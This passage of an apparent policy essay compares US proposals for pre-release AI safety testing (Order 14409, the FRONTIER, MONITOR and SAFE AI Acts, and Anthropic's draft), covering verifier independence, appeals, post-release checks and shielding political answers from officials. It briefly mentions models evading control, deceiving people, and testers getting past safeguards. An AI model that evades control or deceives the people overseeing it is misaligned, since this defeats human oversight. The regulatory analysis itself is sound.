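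The developer should neither choose its examiner nor pay it directly. Between 1930 and 1934, Hollywood's producers heard one another's appeals and had good reason to be lenient. The Foundation for American Innovation expects competition among licensed AI verifiers to produce better work, because developers will avoid slow or incompetent ones and the Commerce Department can revoke the licenses of those that do shoddy work. The threat of losing a license could help a good deal. But a developer might also prefer a verifier that is quick, cheap and undemanding, and officials may not notice poor work until something goes wrong.

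*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment on a similar problem in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

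An AI agency could similarly charge every developer a fee and assign the verifiers itself. Rechecking the verifiers' work would be expensive, because measuring whether a model deceives people is much harder than measuring how much soot comes out of a chimney.

The government could also run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that this might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors, because there are only about five leading developers. But CAISI would need far more money than it has now, and it would compete for staff with companies that can pay much higher salaries.

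### Give reasons, keep checking and leave politics out

Officials who delay or block a model should explain why, and the developer should have a quick way to challenge them. Frankfurter complained that, in New York, a court had little to review when the first official's decision rested on a vague word. A court would also have little to review if the White House asked a developer to hold back a model and nobody wrote down the reasons.

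Written reasons can be dangerous, however, because an explanation of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help criminals do the same. Officials could give the full explanation to the developer and the court, and publish only a shorter one until the developer has fixed the problem. Appeals also take up the time of the few people who understand the tests, and judges may find it hard to decide between two sets of experts.

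Testing should continue after release because rare faults often appear only when many people use a product. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. About 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a trial found it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An AI agency could regularly test models through ordinary user accounts and require developers to report serious incidents. It could order changes to a service the developer controls, but for an open-weight model it could do little more than warn people.

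Continuing supervision could also make developers more cautious than the law requires, as it probably does in China. Any checks after release should therefore cover the same listed dangers as the test before release. Otherwise a company could pass a hacking test before release and later face complaints about its chatbot's jokes.

The last safeguard is a legal separation between tests for danger and tests of viewpoint. Officials who can delay a valuable product have leverage over everything else about it. The American networks adopted the Family Viewing Hour under this kind of pressure. An AI developer waiting for approval might change its model's answers about the president just because an official mentioned them.

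The law could forbid safety officials from asking for changes to a model's political answers or considering those answers when deciding on a release. It could also let a developer use any such request as grounds for appeal. Agencies that want politically neutral models could still test for neutrality when they buy them, through a separate office with no power over releases.

This wall would keep officials from acting on some real dangers. A model that could persuade millions of people to believe a false rumor about an election might do great harm, but a safety office could hardly test for that without judging political speech. Instructions for making a nerve agent are also speech of a kind, so the law would have to list narrow exceptions for dangers like this. Officials might abuse these exceptions, but without the wall they could judge speech without needing an exception.

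### Order 14409 and the proposals in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Anthropic's leaked draft, a separate text, also relies on outside evaluators to look for catastrophic risks.

The July version would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, for continuing assessments. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. To meet the definition, the harm would have to involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce.

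The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

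Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the July version would have overridden stronger state laws, but that neither the revised bill nor its two rivals would. They call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get a license before releasing them. Independent verification organizations would do the checking.

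The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before release or internal use, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties.

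Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would make the government's job harder. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

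The table compares these proposals and the June order against the seven safeguards. A dash marks a point that is unclear from Hashim and colleagues' comparison, the sponsors' announcement and the accounts of Anthropic's draft.

| Safeguard | Order 14409 | FRONTIER Act (July version) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scope and standard | Framework is secret | Thresholds and harms listed; broad test of benefits against risks | — | Government would set safety standards | Harms listed, with thresholds |
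| Deadline and default | Up to 30 days; no stated default | No approval needed; orders expire after 45 or 90 days | No release without approval | — | No approval needed; only a court can block |
| Unseen test questions | Tests are classified | Verifiers propose tests for Commerce to approve | — | — | — |
| Independent testers | Government experts | Licensed verifiers, paid by developers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators | Self-certified evaluators, whom developers may pay |
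| Reasons and appeal | No rights enforceable in court | Written reasons, a hearing, then court | — | Sponsors promise due process | Commerce must go to court first |
| Checks after release | Not public | Continuing assessment and incident reports | — | Incident reports and emergency powers | Periodic evaluations |
| Wall around political views | Benchmark covers hacking | No political harms on the list | — | — | No political harms on the list |

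Anthropic's draft comes closest to *Freedman*, since officials would have to prove their case in court. That rule made sense for films, where wrongly allowing a release usually did little damage. It is riskier for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The draft also requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that it doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws and has suggested that later proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

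The July FRONTIER Act handles this problem better by letting officials act first and then making them justify the order. It would also be the only law under which any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That should prevent a repeat of the Fable directive, unless officials gave a different reason for the restriction. The bill's weak point is testing before release. Sexton notes that it never requires anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should reach the public, and that developers would be paying their own verifiers.

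The SAFE AI Act is stronger on both points. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act's emergency power as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. But evaluators who work inside a company could become close to it, and the draft's limits on the growth of capabilities would give officials far more control over developers than any film board had over studios.

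The July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both list the harms that can justify blocking a model, and neither list includes politics. This limits the stated reasons for blocking a model, but an official could still privately ask a developer to change the model's political answers while a decision is pending. A short addition to any of these bills could explicitly ban such requests.

The order in which a law's provisions take effect matters too. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would get the power to halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues object that 18 months is a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. Officials could also spend more than a year with the power to stop a model but without safety standards or evaluators in place. They were in much the same position when they shut down Fable.
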